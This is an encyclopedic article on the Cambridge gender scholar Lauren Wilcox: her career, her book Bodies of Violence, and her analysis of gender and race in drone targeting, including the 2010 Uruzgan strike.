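# Lauren Wilcox: career and work on gender, bodies and military technology

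## Training, academic posts and the Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies

Lauren Wilcox is a political scientist who directs the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies and writes about war and political violence. She works in International Relations (IR), the academic field that studies politics between and across states, and she argues that its theories of war have neglected the human body, although war consists largely of injuring and killing people. In her account political violence does more than damage bodies that already exist: together with ideas about gender and race, it shapes what kinds of bodies they are and whose deaths count. (A researcher in human–computer interaction has the same name. The two are different people.)

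### Education and first posts

Wilcox earned a BA in International Studies and Political Science at Macalester College in St. Paul, Minnesota, an MSc in International Relations at the London School of Economics, and a PhD in Political Science at the University of Minnesota. The University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies lists the three degrees without years on its page *Centre Director, UCCGS*. She also completed a graduate minor in Feminist Studies during her doctorate, according to *War Beyond the Human*, a page from CRASSH, the Cambridge humanities research centre where she later held a fellowship. The minor helps explain her later work, in which she takes her questions from the study of war and most of her concepts from feminist philosophy.

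Wilcox submitted her doctoral dissertation, *The Body of International Relations*, in November 2011. In it she thanks Raymond Duvall, who supervised the doctorate, and David Blaney, who advised her as an undergraduate at Macalester and continued to mentor her afterwards (Wilcox, 2011). In 2009 she had published an article in *Security Studies*, a main journal of the field, on gender and the "cult of the offensive", scholars' name for the belief, common among European general staffs before 1914, that the attacker has the advantage.

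She then went to Johns Hopkins University as Charles and Amy Scharf Postdoctoral Fellow in the Department of Political Science. She still held the fellowship in the summer of 2013, when she wrote a guest post for The Disorder of Things, a blog about world politics. The blog's editors wrote that she would start as University Lecturer in Gender Studies at Cambridge that autumn.

### Posts at Cambridge

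Wilcox has been at Cambridge ever since. She became Deputy Director of the Centre for Gender Studies and was Acting Director in the first half of 2016, while its director, the political theorist Jude Browne, was on research leave. Wilcox described the change as temporary in the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies' *Annual Report Academic Year 2015/16*, and Browne returned that autumn. In the autumn term of 2017, Wilcox held an Early Career Fellowship at the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), where she worked on a second book, provisionally titled *War Beyond the Human*. Her first, *Bodies of Violence*, came out in 2015 and won awards from the International Studies Association. She is now an Associate Professor and a Fellow of Selwyn College, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dr Lauren Wilcox*.

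Wilcox followed Browne as director of the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies sometime between 2018 and 2023. Browne signed the Centre's *Annual Report Academic Year 2017/18* as its director. Wilcox held the post by the 2022–23 annual report, and in her opening note she thanked Browne for her support as head of the Department of Politics and International Studies.

Browne has nonetheless kept a director's title, and the Centre's website shows both women as directors. In 2008 the Staples Trust, a charitable foundation, paid for a permanent directorship at the Centre, the first permanent post of its kind at Cambridge, and the university appointed Browne as the first Jessica and Peter Frankopan Director of Gender Studies, according to SFCT's *University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies*. (SFCT is the group of Sainsbury family trusts to which the Staples Trust belongs.) Browne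 still holds that post but is on leave from it for as long as she heads the department, according to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Jude Browne*. Wilcox runs the Centre as its Director. An out-of-date entry in the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies staff list still gives Wilcox's title as Deputy Director, a post that Holly Porter had taken over by 2022–23.

### What the Centre does

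The psychoanalyst and feminist writer Juliet Mitchell informally founded the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies in the late 1990s, during what she remembers as a strong backlash against feminism. She and her colleagues chose to stay out of that quarrel and set up a multidisciplinary academic programme to study gender. The Centre now works with more than twenty Cambridge departments, and most of its teachers and supervisors come from them.

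The Centre's main course is a master's degree, the MPhil in Multi-disciplinary Gender Studies. Students take classes in theory and research methods, discuss set texts in a reading seminar, attend a research seminar series and write a dissertation. The 2015/16 intake of 24 students was the Centre's largest up to then. The Centre also has a doctoral programme and hosts senior scholars from elsewhere through the Diane Middlebrook and Carl Djerassi Visiting Professorship. Cynthia Enloe, whose books on militarisation did much to start feminist research on war, held the post in 2022 and lectured on Russia's war in Ukraine. The Centre's *Public Events Programme* lists Gloria Wekker of Utrecht University as the visiting professor for early 2026. Her lecture was on intersectionality, the study of how gender, race and other social divisions work together.

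Public events take up much of the rest of the calendar. The largest of recent years was in April 2023, when a lecture by the philosopher Judith Butler on political attacks on the idea of gender filled the West Road Concert Hall. Wilcox's own theory of the body starts from Butler's.

The Centre also housed a Gender and Technology project, which closed with an event on 3 November 2023. At the event, the Centre marked two years of *The Good Robot*, a podcast with more than 40,000 downloads, and launched the book *Feminist AI*, which Browne edited with Stephen Cave, Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney. Wilcox contributed a chapter to the book. Browne, not Wilcox, led the project as principal investigator, according to the editors' biographies in the bookseller Hugendubel's listing, and Christina Gaw funded it.

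### Teaching and supervision

Wilcox lectures to undergraduates on politics and gender and teaches theory, methods and set texts on the MPhil. She has run both of the Centre's graduate programmes. An older University of Cambridge profile lists her as coordinator of the MPhil, and in October 2024 the Centre was still introducing her to applicants as the MPhil's director. She is now PhD Director and organises the doctoral seminars.

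The theses Wilcox supervises range well beyond war. In 2022–23 her doctoral students included Stefanie Felsberger, studying how women in Egypt and Austria deal with companies that profit from the data in their fertility-tracking apps, and Kyla Piccin, writing on logging and policing at Fairy Creek in Canada. Wilcox has also supervised work closer to her own subject, including a 2015/16 master's dissertation by Heather Spain on masculinity and soldiers' bodies in the British military.

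The nearest match is Lena Moore's doctoral thesis, *Posthuman War: Race, Gender, Technology, and the Making of U.S. Military Futures*. "Posthuman" thinking draws no fixed boundary between humans and the machines, animals and data around them. According to the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies' *Lena Moore*, she studies drones, the growing use of special operations forces and military medicine to understand how the US military imagines future war and American empire. She argues that a military version of the posthuman, which she calls extractive, is important to where both are heading. Moore has since become a postdoctoral fellow in Cambridge's Department of Sociology.

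### Security studies and the missing body

Security studies is the part of IR that deals with war. Wilcox uses the political scientist Stephen Walt's definition of the field as "the study of the threat, use, and control of military force". Its scholars ask, for instance, whether suicide bombing is a rational strategy, or whether precision-guided bombs make an air campaign better at forcing an enemy to give in.

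Wilcox argues that such research portrays people in two ways. Leaders and strategists appear as reasoning minds, and nothing in the theory depends on their having bodies. The people whom armies kill or protect appear as little more than bodies that "breathe, suffer and die". She finds this pattern even in Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), a classic that is unusually frank about the subject. Schelling defines coercion as the threat to hurt people, but in his theory the body is still only something that can feel pain or die. Later writers on "human security" shifted attention from the safety of states to that of individuals, but she objects that they too took the individual as given.

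Wilcox traces the habit to the political philosophy on which IR draws. For Thomas Hobbes, people set up a state to save themselves from violent death, so the living body exists before the politics that protects it. Hobbes also pictured the state as an artificial man, an image that still lets politicians describe enemies as infections or cancers in the nation's body. Wilcox thinks both uses of the body make it look like a sealed natural unit with no political history.

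IR had never neglected the body entirely. When Wilcox introduced the book version of her argument in an online symposium on The Disorder of Things, she wrote that there "is, or was, no theory of the body" in IR, and the "or was" qualifies the claim. Alison Howell, a political scientist at Rutgers University, gave what seems a fairer account of what was new. She wrote in the same symposium that earlier work on the body in IR was piecemeal, though certainly not absent, and that Wilcox's achievement was to make it systematic.

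### Feminist security studies, sex and gender

Much of that earlier work came from feminist security studies, which examines how gender shapes war, security and scholars' theories about them. Feminist scholars have asked why soldiers rape in wartime, how conflicts give men and women different roles, and why observers judge violent women differently from violent men. The best-known early study is Carol Cohn's "Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals" (1987). Cohn spent time among American nuclear strategists as a participant-observer. They spoke of "clean bombs" and "collateral damage", and when they discussed what would survive an attack, they meant the weapons. She concluded that their language left out human suffering and that their calculations depended on this omission.

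Wilcox accepts Cohn's finding but thinks it does not go far enough. Drawing attention to the dead and wounded corrects the strategists, but a corpse in a photograph is again only a body, and viewers may not see a person in it. Her objection is conceptual and does not dispute Cohn's evidence. It also depends on how feminists had come to separate sex from gender.

Sex usually means the bodily traits that mark people as female or male, and gender means the roles and meanings that a society attaches to those traits. A law that conscripts only men selects them by sex, but it reflects beliefs about gender, such as that men should fight and women need protecting, which differ between periods and countries. People also use gender to rank things that have no sex. A state may present itself as firm and rational and its enemy as weak or hysterical, and so claim the status associated with masculinity.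 Feminists could use the distinction between sex and gender to answer people who blamed women's lower status on female physiology. Wilcox objects that the distinction leaves the body itself outside politics, as a blank surface on which culture then writes.

She turns to Butler for an alternative. Butler calls language performative when it has "the capacity to produce what it names". Guards settle what they may do to a prisoner by classing him as an "enemy combatant". Butler holds that sexed bodies come to seem natural in a similar way, through acts and descriptions that people repeat until nobody notices the repetition. Such norms also mark some people's bodies as wrong or unreal, and violence against those people may then hardly register as violence.

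Wilcox changes Butler's theory in two ways. Butler is mainly concerned with gender, but Wilcox also applies the theory to race, religion, sexuality and notions of civilisation where they help to make some people killable and others worth protecting. She also thinks Butler treats bodies as too passive, as if discourse could mould them into anything. In her view, bodies also act on the politics that produces them.

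### Embodiment and biopolitics

Embodiment means living, acting and being treated as a body under social and political relations that shape what that body can do and suffer. One case in Wilcox's dissertation is air war. The crew of a modern bomber, or of a drone thousands of miles away, face almost no danger, while people on the ground may be killed deliberately or by accident. This difference comes from their positions in relation to one another rather than from biology, since a missile would destroy any of their bodies. Wilcox points out that drone crews often see their victims quite clearly, so the common explanation that distance hides the victims cannot account for such killing.

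Biopolitics is the French philosopher Michel Foucault's term for power that works by managing the life and health of populations. He contrasted it with the older power of a sovereign, who could kill his subjects or let them live. In a vaccination campaign, for example, the authorities count people, measure risks and intervene to keep the population well. Such power can also be violent. Wilcox's example is the US prison at Guantánamo Bay, where the military strapped down prisoners who refused food in protest and fed them through tubes. The power to kill cannot easily explain, on its own, why a state would hurt its prisoners and forbid them to die. Wilcox reads the feeding as biopolitical, and also as performative because it recast political protesters as dependants in need of care, like the unconscious or mentally unstable patients on whom doctors use the same procedure.

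## Bodies and political violence in her first book

In her 2009 article, "Gendering the Cult of the Offensive", Wilcox argued that ideas about gender helped sustain the pre-1914 belief in attacking, even though machine guns and barbed wire favoured the defender. People associated new weapons with masculine mastery, nationalists pictured the country as a woman in need of defence, and men earned honour and full citizenship by protecting others.

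*Bodies of Violence* (Oxford University Press, 2015), which grew out of Wilcox's Minnesota dissertation, examines what war and security practices do to bodies and how bodies shape those practices. The International Studies Association's Theory Section and its Feminist Theory and Gender Studies Section both gave the book their best-book awards, according to the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies. In July 2015, The Disorder of Things ran a symposium in which four colleagues examined the book's argument, and Wilcox replied to them.

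### How the argument runs

The book opens in northern Afghanistan in September 2009, after a NATO airstrike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. The tankers had got stuck in a riverbed, and the Taliban had decided to give the fuel to poor villagers. Between 70 and 100 people died, and the fire left their bodies unrecognisable. Village elders asked each family how many relatives it had lost and handed out that number of bodies, then body parts when the bodies ran out. One father took away a piece of flesh and called it his son. Wilcox then remarks that bodies have long been "outside the frame" of IR. A count of the dead would record the strike as a military event, but it would leave out how the elders assigned remains to families when no one could identify them.

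The assumption Wilcox attacks, that the body is complete before politics begins, comes from liberalism as well as from Hobbes. Liberals fear cruelty by the state as well as by strangers, so they give people rights against torture and summary execution. John Stuart Mill made the individual sovereign over "his own body and mind", but Wilcox objects that this makes the body an instrument of the mind. Mill also denied this sovereignty to children and to peoples he called barbarians. In her reading, liberal thinkers took the body of a white, propertied man as the standard and doubted that people with other bodies could reason well enough for public life. She finds that constructivists, the IR scholars who hold that social relations shape what states and people want, also leave the body out of politics by treating it as a "brute fact".

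Paul Kirby, in a footnote to *Bodies, What Matter?* (The Disorder of Things, 2015), saw room for serious debate about whether IR is really so individualist and liberal. This does little to weaken Wilcox's argument, which depends only on the narrower claim that IR scholars of most schools leave the body unexamined.

Wilcox argues that the body is "not given by nature but formed through politics". She draws on Butler's idea that repeated norms make bodies look natural, a process Butler calls materialisation. A reader of the symposium asked what it could mean to "produce" a body, given that humans are mammals. Kirby replied on The Disorder of Things that people change when others describe and classify them, and that bodies also change physically with diet, military training, desk work and medicine.

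Wilcox also takes from Butler the idea of precarity, the vulnerability that comes with having a body. A person depends on other people and on institutions for food, care and recognition, and any of them may withhold these or do harm. Wilcox therefore calls bodies "ontologically precarious", meaning that they exist as they do only under material and political conditions that make them intelligible to others.

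Alison Howell (2015), in *Bodies, and Violence*, asked whether feminist theory, and Butler in particular, was the best place to start. She pointed out that scholars of disability, race and colonialism have their own long traditions of questioning the "natural" body, and that IR scholars hardly discuss medicine, the profession with the most authority over bodies. She credited Butler with undermining the older feminist view that women are naturally peaceful and men violent, but thought Audre Lorde's dispute with the radical feminist Mary Daly was a better guide to the racism in some of that older work. Wilcox, in *Theorizing Embodiment and Making Bodies ‘Matter’*, largely accepted the point. She said she had not meant her choice to exclude anyone, and had started from feminist theory because feminists had long asked how having the "wrong" body deprived women of political standing and full recognition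 as human.

Butler uses the term "normative violence" for the harm that norms do by determining in advance which lives count as human and which deaths are worth grieving. Wilcox argues that physical violence often falls on the people these norms exclude, so the victims of torture tend to be people who are already "unreal" to their torturers. She adds that physical violence produces kinds of people as well as destroying people, as when it turns prisoners into "enemy combatants" and bystanders into "collateral damage".

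The sociologist Kevin McSorley (2015), in *Violence, Norms and Embodiment*, wondered whether this idea explains too much. Wilcox finds normative violence in every case she examines, and he asked where the framework would begin to fail and whether any norms are not violent. He also raised the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai's argument that in some ethnic conflicts, people who are unsure who belongs to which group attack their neighbours partly to settle the doubt, so the killing comes before any clear classification. Wilcox can accommodate this because she also says that violence creates categories. But a theory that fits violence both before and after classification is hard to prove wrong, which was McSorley's original concern.

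Wilcox concludes that scholars who take the body for granted will misread violence, treating it as a tool or a breach of rules and overlooking what it creates. Her own analysis is "constitutive": she asks what must be in place for a practice to be possible and acceptable, rather than what caused a particular attack. Kirby objected in The Disorder of Things that a scholar could agree that norms shape bodies and still deny that this matters much for explaining international politics. He thought such a scholar would be mistaken, but he also thought the book had not shown that IR needed an overhaul. Wilcox answered that she had never intended a general theory of embodiment and doubted that one was feasible or desirable. She claimed that certain kinds of violence, especially those of the "war on terror", make no sense without attention to bodies, so her argument depends mostly on her cases.

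### Force-feeding at Guantánamo Bay

The chapter on Guantánamo shares its title, "Dying Is Not Permitted", with an essay Wilcox published in 2011. In older accounts of sovereign power, a ruler punishes bodies in public to display his strength. Wilcox argues that torture at Guantánamo does not fit this model, because US officials denied it and interrogators worked in secret with methods that left no visible marks. The government's lawyers also defined torture narrowly enough to exclude these methods. An August 2002 memorandum, which Antoine Bousquet quotes in his symposium post for The Disorder of Things, reserved the word for pain as intense as that of serious injury, such as organ failure.

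A rational-actor account, which explains violence by the goals of the people who use it, partly explains this case. Interrogators cause pain because they want information. A dead prisoner can supply none and may become a martyr, so the military has good reason to keep hunger strikers alive. But this account doesn't explain how such a painful procedure could pass for care. Wilcox notes that critics called force-feeding an unwarranted intrusion and defenders called it lifesaving. She thinks both sides missed how it changed the prisoner's standing by making him look like a dependent patient, which made the procedure easier for the public to accept. Her explanation is compatible with the rational-actor account, which answers a different question.

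The hunger strikers also challenge the political theories behind IR. Hobbes assumed that people try above all to stay alive, and liberals assume that citizens can speak and consent. A prisoner who starves himself because nobody will hear him fits neither assumption. Wilcox takes the strikes as evidence that bodies can be "a kind of agent". This point matters a good deal to her because she criticises Butler for making bodies too passive.

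Kirby thought the book had the same fault. He wrote for The Disorder of Things that in practice "it is mainly politics that produces bodies", and seldom the reverse. He added that classing a man as an enemy combatant changes how others value his body but leaves the body itself much the same, whereas turning people into soldiers changes their bodies physically. The criticism seems right about classification but less so about the hunger strikes. A starving body deteriorates at its own pace, and the prison had to organise doctors, tubes and restraints in response. Still, the prisoner chose to strike, and Wilcox's word "agent" blurs the difference between his decision and what his body then did.

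### Suicide bombing and abjection

Wilcox first published her analysis of suicide bombing as a 2013 article in the *International Feminist Journal of Politics*, and it earned an honourable mention for the Cynthia Enloe Award. She asks what the use of the body adds to an attack, regardless of the bomber's intentions, and why people find suicide bombing so frightening and so hard to look away from. Most other research examines motives. Robert Pape, the best-known author in the rational-actor tradition, argued in 2005 that organisations use suicide attacks to coerce democracies into withdrawing troops from territory the organisations regard as their own. Other scholars study what the act means to bombers and their audiences.

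Her answer relies on the abject, a concept from the psychoanalyst Julia Kristeva. The abject is whatever a person must expel to feel like a separate self, and it remains horrifying because it blurs the line between inside and outside. Blood and excrement are everyday examples, and a corpse is the most extreme. A suicide bomber removes the boundary between body and weapon, and the explosion destroys the boundaries between one body and another. Wilcox connects this with the old image of the state as a body with secure borders. In her view, the mutilated flesh shows that whole, bounded bodies and secure states both depend on continual political work.

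After a bombing in Israel, volunteers collect the remains of the dead so that families can bury them according to Jewish law. Wilcox argues that those who gather and identify remains turn flesh back into persons, and so help to define who belongs to the nation as an Israeli Jew. A rational-actor theory leaves out this labour because it doesn't change the attacker's aims or chances of success.

Wilcox also discusses female bombers, whom commentators often portray as victims. She thinks they also disturb people because many cultures already treat women's bodies as abject and nationalists expect women to bear and raise the next generation. A woman who uses her body to kill therefore seems monstrous and threatens the nation's image of itself.

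It is hard to show that the body itself accounts for the fear of suicide attacks. A car bomb on a timer also leaves remains that nobody can identify. Only a suicide attack mixes the bomber's flesh with that of the victims, so the people who recover the dead must separate enemy from citizen by hand. Wilcox's theory is most distinctive here. But people may also fear suicide attacks for a simpler reason. A bomber can choose the moment, walk past guards and blend into a crowd, and no threat of punishment will deter someone who intends to die. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare public reactions to different kinds of bombing, which Wilcox's interpretive method does not call for.

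### Airport body scanners

Wilcox examines what airport screening does to travellers who are not attackers. A rational-actor theorist would explain screening simply as a deterrent, since it raises the chance of catching an attacker. Airport security first handles travellers as patterns of information, such as records and biometric measurements. It then treats them as suspicious flesh, using a scanner to look beneath their clothes for the truth about them. The scan produces more data, which staff or software check for signs of risk. Officials thus use the body as the final proof of who is safe, although they know it only through a machine's rendering.

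On American scanners of the period, an officer pressed a button for male or female before each scan, and the software flagged whatever did not match the expected shape. Transgender travellers, or anyone else whose body differed from the officer's guess, could set off an alarm and be searched while carrying nothing dangerous. A theorist of deterrence would class these alarms as false positives. Wilcox also explains who bears them and why. The designers built a norm about sexed bodies into a device for detecting weapons, so the device treated departures from the norm as threats. Of her cases, this one makes a norm's effect easiest to check. It also supports her broader point that sex is a less stable fact than security officials assume.

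Howell observed that violence is a concept and "not merely a bare fact", and that Wilcox uses it to group practices as different as detention, bombing and airport security. Wilcox describes airport screening as the management of violence, which is a more careful claim than the book's title suggests. But she also says that norms are violent in themselves, and on that view a scanner does violence to the travellers it misreads. Readers who find this use of the word too broad can still accept her account of how scanners sort people.

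The chapter's discussion of travellers' lived experience exposes another limit of her approach. McSorley asked what would happen if the people in her cases could "speak back to theory". He accepted that the book was not an ethnography but doubted that its concepts would remain unchanged if passengers and prisoners had more of a voice in it. He recommended combining the book with testimony, literature and studies of how people live with such norms from day to day.

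### Vulnerability and pain

In her last chapter, Wilcox applies the theory to the "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that states must shield their people from genocide and other mass violence, and that outsiders may step in when a state fails to do so. Its supporters think of harm as something that happens to bodies that already exist. Wilcox starts from Butler's view that everyone is vulnerable and asks how politics has made some people easy to harm and others almost invulnerable. She therefore also considers the would-be rescuers, because their safety and power are part of the same relations that expose other people to danger.

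Bousquet was unsure how far this departs from ordinary liberal concern. He wrote for The Disorder of Things that liberals since Jeremy Bentham have treated pain as a plain evil, and that the 2001 report setting out the doctrine gave the relief of suffering as the main purpose of intervention. Medieval Christians, however, believed that suffering could bring them closer to God. Bousquet asked whether Wilcox wants only equal recognition of everyone's pain or also wants to give suffering some positive value again. He also warned against dismissing the moral progress that has come from the modern aversion to pain.

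The Guantánamo chapter suggests a position between Bentham's and the Christian view. Wilcox writes there that "the body in pain here is a call for recognition". A hunger striker's pain can carry a political demand without being good in itself, and one can take the demand seriously while wishing he did not need to make it. This position gives pain more significance than Bentham would, since he would treat it only as a harm to reduce, but far less than the Christian view does.

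### Gender as practice and the military body

Wilcox returned to Butler's account of gender in "Practicing Gender, Queering Theory", a 2017 article in the *Review of International Studies*. By then many IR scholars had taken up "practice theory" to study world politics through what diplomats, soldiers and officials routinely do. Wilcox argued that feminist and queer theorists, who question fixed categories of sex and sexuality, had long analysed gender in this way, and that practice theorists in IR had neglected their work. Butler had defined gender as "the repeated stylization of the body", which people carry out through dress, posture and speech.

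If gender depends on repetition, people can also repeat it differently. Butler suggested that parody could weaken gender norms by making the performance visible. In *Bodies of Violence*, Wilcox noted a limit to applying this idea to war, where there may be no single structure like gender for individuals to obey or mock. Power over bodies in war is more scattered among states, armed groups and individuals.

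Wilcox says that societies measure people against a standard body, which is young, healthy, male and not marked by race. Bousquet asked on The Disorder of Things whether modern armed forces still need that standard. The book's chapter on drones, which draws on the theorists Donna Haraway and Katherine Hayles, describes an operator whose sex makes no difference to the job. Bousquet went further and imagined that some disabilities might suit a person for cybernetic prosthetics. An air force could then recruit without prejudice and be no less dangerous to the people it targets, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that loosening such norms will reduce violence. Bousquet did not claim that discrimination had ended, but he thought that scholars should also watch for new ways of ranking bodies. The science of military performance may produce rankings that the familiar categories of gender, race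 and disability may not capture.

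## Gender and race in drone targeting

*Bodies of Violence* has a chapter on precision warfare, in which armed forces use guided bombs and drones to hit chosen buildings or people. The chapter opens with Brandon Bryant, who helped to operate a US drone from a windowless container in New Mexico. In the 16 seconds between the launch of a missile and its impact on a house in Afghanistan, Bryant saw what looked like a child walk round the corner. He and the pilot asked about it in a chat window, and a stranger in a command centre replied that it was a dog, so no child was mourned or counted among the dead. Wilcox tells the story to show how detailed a drone's pictures are and how many people help decide what they show.

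Guided weapons made up 7 per cent of the bombs used in the Gulf War of 1991 and about 60 per cent in the opening phase of the war in Afghanistan. Wilcox thinks they appeal to liberal states because they keep the bombers safe, make killing look like risk management, and let governments describe civilian deaths as accidents. Engineers rate guided bombs by the radius around the target within which half of them land. But a bomb that lands exactly where the crew aimed it can still kill the wrong people, because someone has to identify the people there first and may get it wrong.

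That decision is the subject of Wilcox's *Embodying algorithmic war* (2017), an article in the journal *Security Dialogue*. Algorithmic war is the use of data analysis and software to identify threats and choose targets. Wilcox argues that drone warfare is "both embodied and embodying", though critics and admirers alike often call it disembodied because the crews are out of danger and machines do much of the looking. Amoore and Raley (2017), in *Securing with algorithms*, their introduction to the same issue, quote her question: "how bodies are corporealized in drone assemblages". The drone assemblage is the aircraft, sensors, software, crews, analysts and commanders that together carry out a strike. Drone operations depend on many people. The sociologist Alexander Holder, in *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*, cites an estimate that one Predator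 or Reaper needs 61 people near the war zone and 149 in the United States to operate for 24 hours.

### Posthuman bodies and necropolitics

Wilcox calls the bodies involved in drone targeting posthuman because they have no fixed boundary with the machines and data around them. She takes the idea partly from the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, whose cyborg, part organism and part machine, represents people whose bodies and tools have developed together. "The machine is us", Haraway writes, "an aspect of our embodiment". Haraway also traces the cyborg to military research and global capitalism, so Wilcox has no reason to expect the merging of people and machines to be liberating. She uses the cyborg to ask who draws the line between a person and a weapon, and where they draw it.

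Wilcox takes from N. Katherine Hayles the view that the posthuman subject is "an amalgam" whose boundaries are always under construction, and a distinction between the body and embodiment. Hayles argues that a body can easily become information but embodiment cannot, because it belongs to a particular person in particular circumstances. A drone's camera, for instance, can show a traveller as a labelled warm shape without recording why the traveller is on the road. Wilcox therefore rejects the idea that data and machine intelligence take decisions away from humans. She argues that people still decide, but with bodies and perceptions that the technology has changed.

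Necropolitics is the philosopher Achille Mbembe's term for power that works by deciding who may be killed or exposed to death. Drone warfare combines it with the biopolitics that Wilcox had found at Guantánamo. Officials watch, count and classify people, as they might in a public health campaign, then use those classifications to choose whom to kill.

In the article, Wilcox distinguishes three ways drone warfare makes bodies. The algorithmic way is through data, as when US forces carry out a "signature strike" on people whose behaviour fits a pattern, without knowing who they are. The visual way is through the video feed, and the affective way is through the crew's feelings, which influence how they read both data and video. She develops this argument through one strike that has an unusually full record.

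### The strike in Uruzgan

At three in the morning on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, to look for a Taliban explosives factory. The village was deserted, and intercepted radio messages called on insurgents to prepare an attack. When the crew of a gunship noticed vehicles heading towards Khod, a Predator drone crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada joined in watching them.

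In Holder's account, the Predator crew spent almost four hours reporting what they saw to an air controller in Khod, who kept the Special Forces commander informed. Image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and typed their findings into a chat room. The vehicles soon turned away from the village, but the crew called this "flanking" and "tactical manoeuvring". At 8:46, with the commander's authorisation, two Kiowa helicopters fired on all three vehicles and destroyed them, by then 21 kilometres from Khod. The passengers were unarmed Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban have persecuted, and they had travelled together in the dark for safety.

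Wilcox writes of a massacre of 23 people, which appears to be the official figure. The geographer Derek Gregory puts the dead at 15 or 16 in *Meatspace?*, a blog post that discusses her article. The US military report of May 2010 counted 23 dead and 12 wounded, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, while the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) gave the toll as "up to 23". But according to Holder's article, the military investigators concluded that as many as 16 people died. In *compliance trap*, a later report for the campaign group Article 36, Holder (2022) puts the toll at as many as 23. Gregory writes in *Under Afghan Skies (1)* that the toll is still unclear, and that the US Army made 23 compensation payments to the families of the dead.

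### Men, women and children on the screen

At first the crew spoke of "individuals", "passengers" and "guys". At 5:34 the pilot and the sensor operator, who controls the camera, thought they saw a rifle, and the crew began to speak of "MAMs", or military-aged males. US forces use this label for men and older boys in an area under surveillance, and often treat them as possible fighters. In *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, which reconstructs these hours, Gregory cites the political scientist Jamie Allinson, who finds a necropolitical logic in the term because belonging to the category is itself treated as a lethal threat.

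Two minutes later the screeners reported a child beside one of the vehicles. The sensor operator swore and doubted there would be children out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children and slow to report rifles. When the screeners counted two children, the pilot told the controller there were two "possible" ones. The children were later called "adolescents", and the sensor operator remarked that teenagers can fight. Meanwhile the pilot had seen what he took for a scuffle in a truck and reported the "potential use of human shields", treating a possible sign of civilians as further evidence of an enemy.

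Around dawn the passengers got out to pray. "That's what they do", one of the crew said, meaning the Taliban. A woman from the party later recalled that men and women got out together. If she was right, women were in the open more than two hours before the strike, while the crew were watching for weapons.

Seven minutes after the helicopters fired, a safety observer who had joined the crew asked whether the people near the wreckage were wearing burqas. The sensor operator said it looked that way. The pilot replied, "They were all PIDed [positively identified] as males, though", and added that there were no females in the group. The sensor operator then noticed someone with jewellery "like a girl", but settled the question by saying "if he's a girl, he's a big one". Gregory notes that the crew then relaxed and began to joke about the wounded.

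The exchange came too late to have caused the strike, but it shows the crew using an earlier classification to overrule what they could see. They abandoned that classification only after the helicopter pilots had reported people in brightly coloured dresses. At 9:10 the crew's intelligence coordinator said he could see women and children, and the crew's certainty turned to unease. Gender, which had helped the crew identify an enemy, now helped them recognise civilians. If the passengers had all been men, the mistake might have taken longer to discover.

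### From legible bodies to prejudice

Wilcox's argument extends beyond the bigotry of one crew. People who choose targets from the air cannot question anybody, so they must make bodies legible by sorting shapes on a screen into kinds. They rely on ideas about how men, women and Afghans look and behave, which leads to mistakes. Wilcox argues that software does not solve this problem, because gender persists in the algorithms and is "put into the service of the violence it enables".

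Gregory largely agrees with Wilcox on legibility. He takes up legal scholar Christiane Wilke's point that people under drones must continually act like civilians for watchers they cannot see. The Hazaras failed to look like civilians because they took sensible precautions. Gregory writes in *A landscape of interferences* that nobody involved had a clear and full view. The strike was therefore not an example of the "God-trick", Haraway's name for the claim to see everything from nowhere. This fits Wilcox's attack on the belief that drones provide perfect vision.

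He also notes that other people saw the same pictures and doubted the crew, which is more awkward for Wilcox. Many of the analysts in Florida and the staff at an operations centre in Kandahar were unconvinced that the passengers were legitimate targets. After the morning change of shift, the Kandahar staff consulted a military lawyer and agreed to send helicopters to stop the vehicles and find out who was in them. So people could watch the video and use the military's categories without concluding that they were seeing an enemy. But the doubters had made some of the same errors as the crew. The screeners also identified rifles that were not there, and they used the term "MAM" in their own messages. Wilcox can fairly say that the category was the military's, even if the crew applied it with unusual zeal.

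The evidence on race is also mixed. When the crew could see no guns, the pilot said that Afghans had taken to hiding them in their "man dresses", so traditional clothing became a reason for suspicion. This and the remark about prayer strongly support Wilcox's view that the crew treated ordinary signs of being Afghan and Muslim as signs of hostility. However, some of the suspicion came from the Afghan forces in Khod, who told the Americans that nobody drove down from there at night with their lights on, and that they had seen Taliban reinforcements arrive this way before. They were wrong too, but they were judging by local experience of the road, while the crew drew its own inferences from clothing and prayer.

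### What the transcript leaves out

Holder warns against using the crew's words to explain the whole operation. The transcript combines the crew's intercom with their radio traffic, so everyone else appears only when speaking on the crew's channel. He gives an example from the opening of Andrew Cockburn's book *Kill Chain*. Shortly before the strike, the sensor operator told the intelligence coordinator, "Remember, Killchain!" Cockburn presented this as a reminder to focus on "the business at hand", and a reader would naturally connect it with the military term for the steps from finding a target to destroying it. But the safety observer told investigators that crews typed the word into the chat room to tell others to keep irrelevant messages out.

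Holder thinks that readers who rely on the transcript blame a few unpleasant individuals for the failure of a large organisation. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the main investigation, listed the crew's actions as one of four causes, along with poor command posts, the commander's decision and ill-defined terminology. A second investigation, by Brigadier General Robert Otto, found that McHale had overstated the crew's role. At Kandahar that night, three senior officers were asleep, and the captain on duty had been in his post for three weeks. The US commander in Afghanistan formally reprimanded four officers, some of them battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior ones, according to DVIDS (2010), the US military's media service.

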